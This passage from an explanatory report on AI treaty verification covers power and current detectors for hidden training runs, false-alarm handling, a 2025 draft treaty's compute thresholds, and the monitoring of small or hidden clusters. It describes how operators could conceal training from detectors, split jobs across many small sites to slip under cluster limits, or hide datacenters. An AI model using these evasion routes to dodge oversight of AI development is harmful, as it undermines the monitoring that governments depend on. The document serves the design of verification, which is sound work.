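With the threshold set so that 1 percent of inference windows raised a false alarm, the detector identified at least 96 percent of unconcealed training runs, even when the rhythm drifted a lot. The detection rate of a simpler test for a fixed frequency fell from 98 percent to 23 percent as the drift increased. An ordinary meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second blurs the rhythm and cuts detection to 32 percent.

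Kimpson and colleagues also simulated operators who tried to conceal their training. The most successful strategy hid 73 percent of windows, and 13 percent of runs escaped detection for a whole day, or 288 windows. If each window had an independent 27 percent chance of revealing the run, only 4 percent of runs would escape detection for even ten windows. But some runs showed up often and others almost never, so watching for longer did little to catch the well-hidden ones. In small training experiments, the same strategy needed 93 percent more computing to reach the same result.

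These figures depend on how realistic the simulation is. The training part uses published measurements, but nobody has checked it in detail against a real facility, because operators keep the necessary data private. The researchers built the inference part themselves and have not compared it with real recordings. Some permitted work, such as processing a large batch of documents, may have a rhythm like training. And if the rules allow small training runs, the detector can't distinguish them from forbidden large ones by their rhythm.

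### Comparing a chip's current with its declared work

Sensors closer to the chip pick up more detail. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. A classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including on previously unseen models. The chip's own power readings contain similar information, but the operator's software reports them and could falsify them. Under the hardest form of concealment tested, the classifier's detection rate was 48 to 88 percent (95 percent confidence interval). An additional test raised the detection rate to at least 98 percent.

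This kind of classifier has to learn from examples of forbidden work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead tried recording the permitted work and flagging everything else. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 and fitted a detector to three declared activities: idling, reading prompts and generating text. An alarm started when the detector flagged three of five consecutive windows.

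The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of training windows, although it had learned from no examples of training. In recordings from one test day, it found all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but 29 minutes of that time. It raised none during those 29 minutes, but that is too short a test to rule out several false alarms an hour during inference.

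The signature of text generation was fairly stable. The detector flagged only 0.6 percent of windows in two recordings it had not learned from. When its reference came from a few minutes on one day, however, it flagged 29 percent of text generation on other days. Inspectors would therefore need to record the permitted work on several days, and be present to make sure the recordings contain nothing else. The experiment used a single small model, with 168 million weights. A commercial datacenter runs many models under changing loads, and the reference would have to include every kind of permitted work.

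Probes on individual chips also weaken the random draw. With chip logs, the operator doesn't learn which chips the inspector picked until the job has run. But the operator can see a probe before the job starts and keep the job off that chip. To prevent this, the inspector would have to fit probes to every chip, or put identical sealed boxes on all of them and secretly switch on a random few.

### False alarms

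Most of the earlier calculations assumed that an innocent chip never looks guilty. Now suppose that a check wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent chips. An inspector who makes 459 checks in an innocent datacenter should expect between four and five alarms, and the chance of at least one is

$$1-0.99^{459} \approx 99\%$$

This is the same calculation that led to 459 checks. A sample large enough to find a 1 percent share of participating chips is also large enough to turn up a 1 percent error.

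If 1 percent of the chips did take part in a forbidden job, and the check recognises all of them, the inspector should expect about nine alarms. Counting alarms doesn't separate guilty operators from innocent ones well. An inspector who accused every operator with seven or more alarms would accuse nearly a fifth of the innocent ones and miss nearly a fifth of the guilty ones.

#### Raising the threshold

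The inspector can demand stronger evidence before flagging a chip, but will then miss more participating chips. Suppose the check gives each chip a score, scores follow a bell curve, and participating chips score three standard deviations higher on average. The table shows the effect of stricter thresholds when 1 percent of the chips took part.

| False-alarm rate per check | Trace rate | Checks for 99% detection | False alarms if innocent |
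|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75% | 610 | 6 |
| 0.1% | 46% | 990 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 24% | 1,950 | 0.2 |

Making the false-alarm rate a hundred times lower takes about three times as many checks. This is worthwhile if checks are easy to run and participating chips sometimes score very high, but it fails if the threshold ends up above all their scores.

Kimpson's experiment shows how this can happen. One version of the detector had learned only from text generation. When its threshold was also based on text generation, its alarm was on for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle. Adding idle time to the data used to set the threshold stopped these alarms, but the detector then missed all 188 hidden episodes. An inspector who judged it by its lack of false alarms would have thought it was working perfectly. Kimpson exposed the problem by testing it on recordings of known training, of which it flagged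 only 0.17 percent.

#### Checking twice

A second, more careful check of the flagged chips can remove most false alarms without a stricter threshold. Suppose the second check wrongly confirms one innocent chip in 1,000 and correctly confirms 95 percent of participating ones. After 459 first checks, the inspector needs to run the second check on only about five chips in an innocent datacenter and nine in a guilty one. The chance of accusing an innocent operator falls from 99 percent to about 0.5 percent, while the chance of catching a guilty one falls only from 99 to 98.7 percent. Because so few chips need the second check, it can take as much time and effort as a site visit or a long rerun.

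For a power meter, the second stage can be more readings. At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, 288 windows a day produce about three false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the windows. They calculate $p$, the fraction of innocent windows that score at least as high as the one observed, and convert it into

$$e = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

They multiply these values as the windows arrive and raise an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. An ordinary window, with $p$ at 50 percent, multiplies the product by 0.7, and a suspicious one, with $p$ at 1 percent, multiplies it by 5. For an innocent datacenter, $e$ averages 1, so the product behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with \$1 and plays a fair game. The gambler's chance of ever reaching \$1,000 is at most one in 1,000. In 2,000 simulated innocent days, the test raised three false alarms.

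Both methods assume that errors are independent. If a permitted job produces a repeating pattern like training's, it will look suspicious in every window, and more readings from the same meter will only strengthen the false accusation. The second check should therefore use a different kind of evidence, such as a rerun of the work that the operator declared for that time. Baker and colleagues would first ask the operator for an explanation, then move to a focused investigation or more intrusive checks if the explanation was unconvincing. They would consider a temporary shutdown or partial penalties only after that.

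## The 2025 draft treaty: monitoring every large cluster instead of a sample

A random sample leaves most chips unexamined. Some researchers consider that too risky and would monitor every large group of chips all the time. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, wrote a full draft treaty on this principle. They fear that AI much smarter than humans would lead to human extinction, but acknowledge that the United States and China, which would lead the agreement, were not worried enough in 2025 to sign it.

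### Thresholds and duties

| What the draft limits | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of models older than the treaty | Above $10^{23}$ FLOP | Banned |
| Any other training | Above $10^{22}$ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| A cluster of chips | Above 16 H100-equivalents of speed, or 1,280 GB of chip memory | Must be in a declared, monitored facility |

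The ban starts at a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, so the draft would prohibit training it again.

The draft treaty counts chips as part of the same cluster if they share a building, have links between servers faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on a job. Sixteen H100s cost about \$500,000 in 2025, so the treaty would affect few hobbyists. Sixteen H100s working with 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed would take about a week to perform $10^{22}$ FLOP and two years to perform $10^{24}$.

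Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters above the limit, move them into declared facilities and hand over a register of the chips. Large datacenters could stay where they are, in private hands. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger site and use them remotely.

Parties would accept continuous on-site verification of how the chips are used. The draft's methods include resident inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, and reruns of declared work. If these can't provide enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would have to keep confirming that they stay off.

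### Why watch everything?

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the world's stock. They also think a single violation could be fatal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty can survive the occasional new nuclear state, but they hold that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once.

Under the draft treaty, detecting a training run after the fact may be too late. By the treaty's figures, 10,000 H100s can reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in 1.2 days, long before a monthly sample would find the evidence. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains why finding a finished model doesn't undo the damage. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and its weights are easy to copy, so other states may never be able to confirm that its owner deleted every copy.

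The draft treaty relies on permanent inspectors partly because chips cannot yet report reliably on their own use when a state tries to cheat. Scher and colleagues expect chips that can do this to be another two to five years away, and hope they will eventually allow remote monitoring.

### What sampling spares the operator

The draft treaty reveals more about a training run than Shavit's proposal, under which the inspector sees hashes and learns whether a transcript passed. Anyone who wants to train a model with more than $10^{22}$ FLOP has to give the treaty's technical staff supervised access to all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve the run in writing, so an American company would need a Chinese official's permission, and vice versa. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the plan's risks.

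The draft gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites such as military datacenters, but acknowledges that other parties may find this unfair. A government that won't have foreign inspectors permanently in such a building might still accept an occasional request to have one server examined outside it.

A permanent inspector presence has some precedent. A 1987 missile treaty allowed American and Soviet inspectors to monitor the exits of former missile factories for thirteen years. They could weigh vehicles and sometimes X-ray them, but could not enter the factories. The draft treaty would require much more access.

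Sampling also uses little chip time, at least for large jobs. Baker roughly estimated that random inspections would take 0.006 percent of the world's chip time. Switching off chips that inspectors can't verify means losing all of their output, so Barnett treats it as a last resort.

### Where sampling stops being cheap

The cost advantage depends on the size of the job. One example is a job that runs in the same datacenter of 100,000 H100s for 90 days at full 16-bit speed and leaves a trace on every chip it uses.

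| Job size (FLOP) | Chips in the job | Checks for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{26}$ | 12,900 | 34 |
| $10^{25}$ | 1,290 | 355 |
| $10^{24}$ | 129 | 3,500 |
| $10^{23}$ | 13 | 29,800 |
| $10^{22}$ | 2 | 90,000 |

Lowering the threshold a hundredfold, from $10^{26}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP, takes about a hundred times as many checks. Below $10^{24}$ FLOP, the sample starts to include a large share of the datacenter's chips. The smallest job fits on two chips, and an inspector who checks 90 percent of the chips has a 1 percent chance of missing both. If the job used only one chip, 99 percent detection would require checking 99 percent of the chips.

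Shavit's formula gives about 1.5 million checks a year worldwide to catch a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP with 90 percent probability, based on the chip stock of late 2025. That would take 1,500 inspectors, each doing 1,000 checks a year. Catching a run of $10^{23}$ FLOP would take 15,000 inspectors.

At some point it becomes cheaper to station inspectors at a datacenter permanently. The American nuclear regulator stations two at every commercial nuclear plant. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 datacenters worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, so two inspectors at each would take 670 to 2,650 people. The comparison is crude because many of those datacenters hold no AI chips and two people can't watch a site around the clock, but it suggests that sampling stops saving staff somewhere around the draft's limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP.

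### Better algorithms lower the threshold

The faster algorithms improve, the sooner a treaty would have to lower its threshold. Scher and colleagues assume that the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times, and Barnett cites estimates from three to 60. A hundredfold fall would take more than six years at a twofold annual rate, about four at threefold and just over one at 60-fold.

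The world's stock of chips is growing too. If it keeps growing by a factor of 2.6 a year while the computing needed for a dangerous capability falls by two-thirds each year, the number of checks needed rises almost eightfold a year. Starting from 15,300 checks for a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP, the number would pass 900,000 after two years.

By contrast, the very largest runs are growing about fivefold a year, according to the safety report. That is faster than the chip stock is growing, so the number of checks needed to catch one of these runs would fall by nearly half each year.

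Small secret projects may also benefit less from new algorithms than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits depend on scale: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. If later advances follow the same pattern, the computing needed on a small cluster will fall more slowly. However, the estimate relies on extrapolation, so a treaty would have to allow for the possibility that it is wrong.

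The draft treaty tries to stop the amount of computing needed for training from falling by banning research that makes training much more efficient. This ban is hard to enforce. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models. The draft lets anyone own up to 16 without monitoring. Researchers usually need more chips to confirm that an idea works at scale, which gives inspectors a better chance of noticing the work.

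Scher also expects AI systems to do much, perhaps all, of AI research by the time such a treaty takes effect. The draft assumes, based on a judgement from August 2025, that running existing models is safe. If models can do the forbidden research, inspectors would have to monitor how people run them as well as how they train them, and a few chips could be enough for a violation.

### Training across many small sites

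The DiLoCo training method reduces the need for fast links between sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their changes, instead of exchanging updates after every step, which cuts traffic up to 500-fold. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports tests in which a newer version ran about as fast across separate sites as in one datacenter, while the ordinary method became more than ten times slower.

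Splitting a job this way doesn't change the number of random checks if the catalogue lists every chip. But it means the catalogue can't leave out clusters for being too small to run a large job.

Splitting a job across small clusters threatens the draft's cluster limit in the same way. Nine clusters of 16 H100s could together perform $10^{24}$ FLOP in 90 days. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that splitting the work across eight sites is equivalent to having 1.5 times less computing. Allowing for that loss, a cheater would need about 13 clusters, or \$6.5 million worth of chips. The clusters would break the treaty as soon as they worked together, but inspectors would have to discover the connection between them.

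The memory limit is meant to make this harder, since each site normally has to hold the whole model. It is less effective if the sites split the model between them, as the company Pluralis Research has done with a model of 8 billion weights. Barnett suggests lowering the cluster limit further or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. A lower limit would bring more small owners under inspection, and a skilled operator might disguise the traffic.

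Epoch AI doubts that training over the public internet will catch up with the largest training runs this decade. At the end of 2025, the biggest internet-based projects had used about 1,000 times less computing than those runs. That gap is reassuring for a limit of $10^{26}$ FLOP, but not for the draft's limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP, which one network, Templar, was already fast enough to reach in 13 days.

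### Hidden facilities are the first thing to fail

Koopmanschap and Barten ask which parts of a treaty stop working as its threshold falls. They consider three tasks: monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones.

Monitoring known chips gets more expensive but remains possible, because inspectors know where the chips are and can have them switched off as a last resort. New chips can also be tracked as long as a few companies control production. A secret factory would become more feasible if simpler chips were enough for a violation, but it would still be easier to find than the small datacenters that used its chips.

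As clusters get smaller, finding hidden facilities is the first part of monitoring to fail. At 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, a datacenter needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. At 1 megawatt, it can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioners. In one test on satellite images, a classifier found every datacenter above 10 megawatts but missed all four that were smaller.

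Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10-megawatt figure rests on this single study and that intelligence agencies may do better. The figure also holds only if nobody is trying to hide the building. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors would struggle to find underwater datacenters.

A fairly small site could break the draft treaty. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 1,000 H100s reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in 12 days, and 100 reach it in 117. They think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult. They would search using sales records, interviews, sting operations and whistleblowers, and allow two years to find the smallest clusters.

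The draft also provides for short-notice inspections of suspected sites, but its Executive Council must approve each one by consensus. The council's first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not let states refuse such inspections, though Scher notes that nobody has yet used its procedure for them.

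Replacing a sample with full monitoring improves the inspection of known chips, which is already the easier task. It does not help find hidden sites, just as more thorough visits to Iraq's declared nuclear facilities would not have revealed the undeclared ones.

### Looking for chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart conclude in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors should mainly track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret datacenters. A state could split 100,000 H100s among 20 sites that draw about 6 megawatts each, too small for satellites to detect reliably. The work chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year. If that continues for five years, a 10-megawatt site will hold the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s.

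They also point out that most datacenters have nothing to do with AI, so searching them all would expose government networks and other secrets for little benefit. Still, they would monitor datacenter construction as a backup.

This fits Koopmanschap and Barten's findings well. If every new chip goes straight into a monitored facility, inspectors have to search for hidden ones only once, when the treaty begins. But the chips already sold are a problem even if inspectors find nearly all of them. If they account for 99.9 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025, the missing 20,000 could together reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in 14 hours, or $10^{26}$ in about two months.

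### Disagreements about facts and about risk

Research could settle some of these disputes. Researchers can measure how quickly the computing needed for a given capability falls, and how much a training run loses when it is spread over hundreds of sites. Governments could test their search methods by having one team hide a cluster of 1,000 chips and another look for it.

Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. A 10 percent chance of missing a forbidden run may be acceptable if the threat of punishment deters most operators and the world can recover from an occasional violation. That chance is far too high for Scher and colleagues, who consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction intolerable and would accept foreign inspectors and limits on research to reduce it. Someone who thinks extinction is much less likely, or who worries more about governments abusing such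 powers, could reasonably reject these measures.

People disagree about the threshold both because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model takes and because they differ on how much margin to leave. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that ban training above a fixed size. One sets the limit at $10^{24}$ FLOP, one at $10^{25}$ and two at $10^{27}$. With the chips of late 2025, enforcing these limits by sampling would take about 1,500 checks a year worldwide for the highest and 1.5 million for the lowest.
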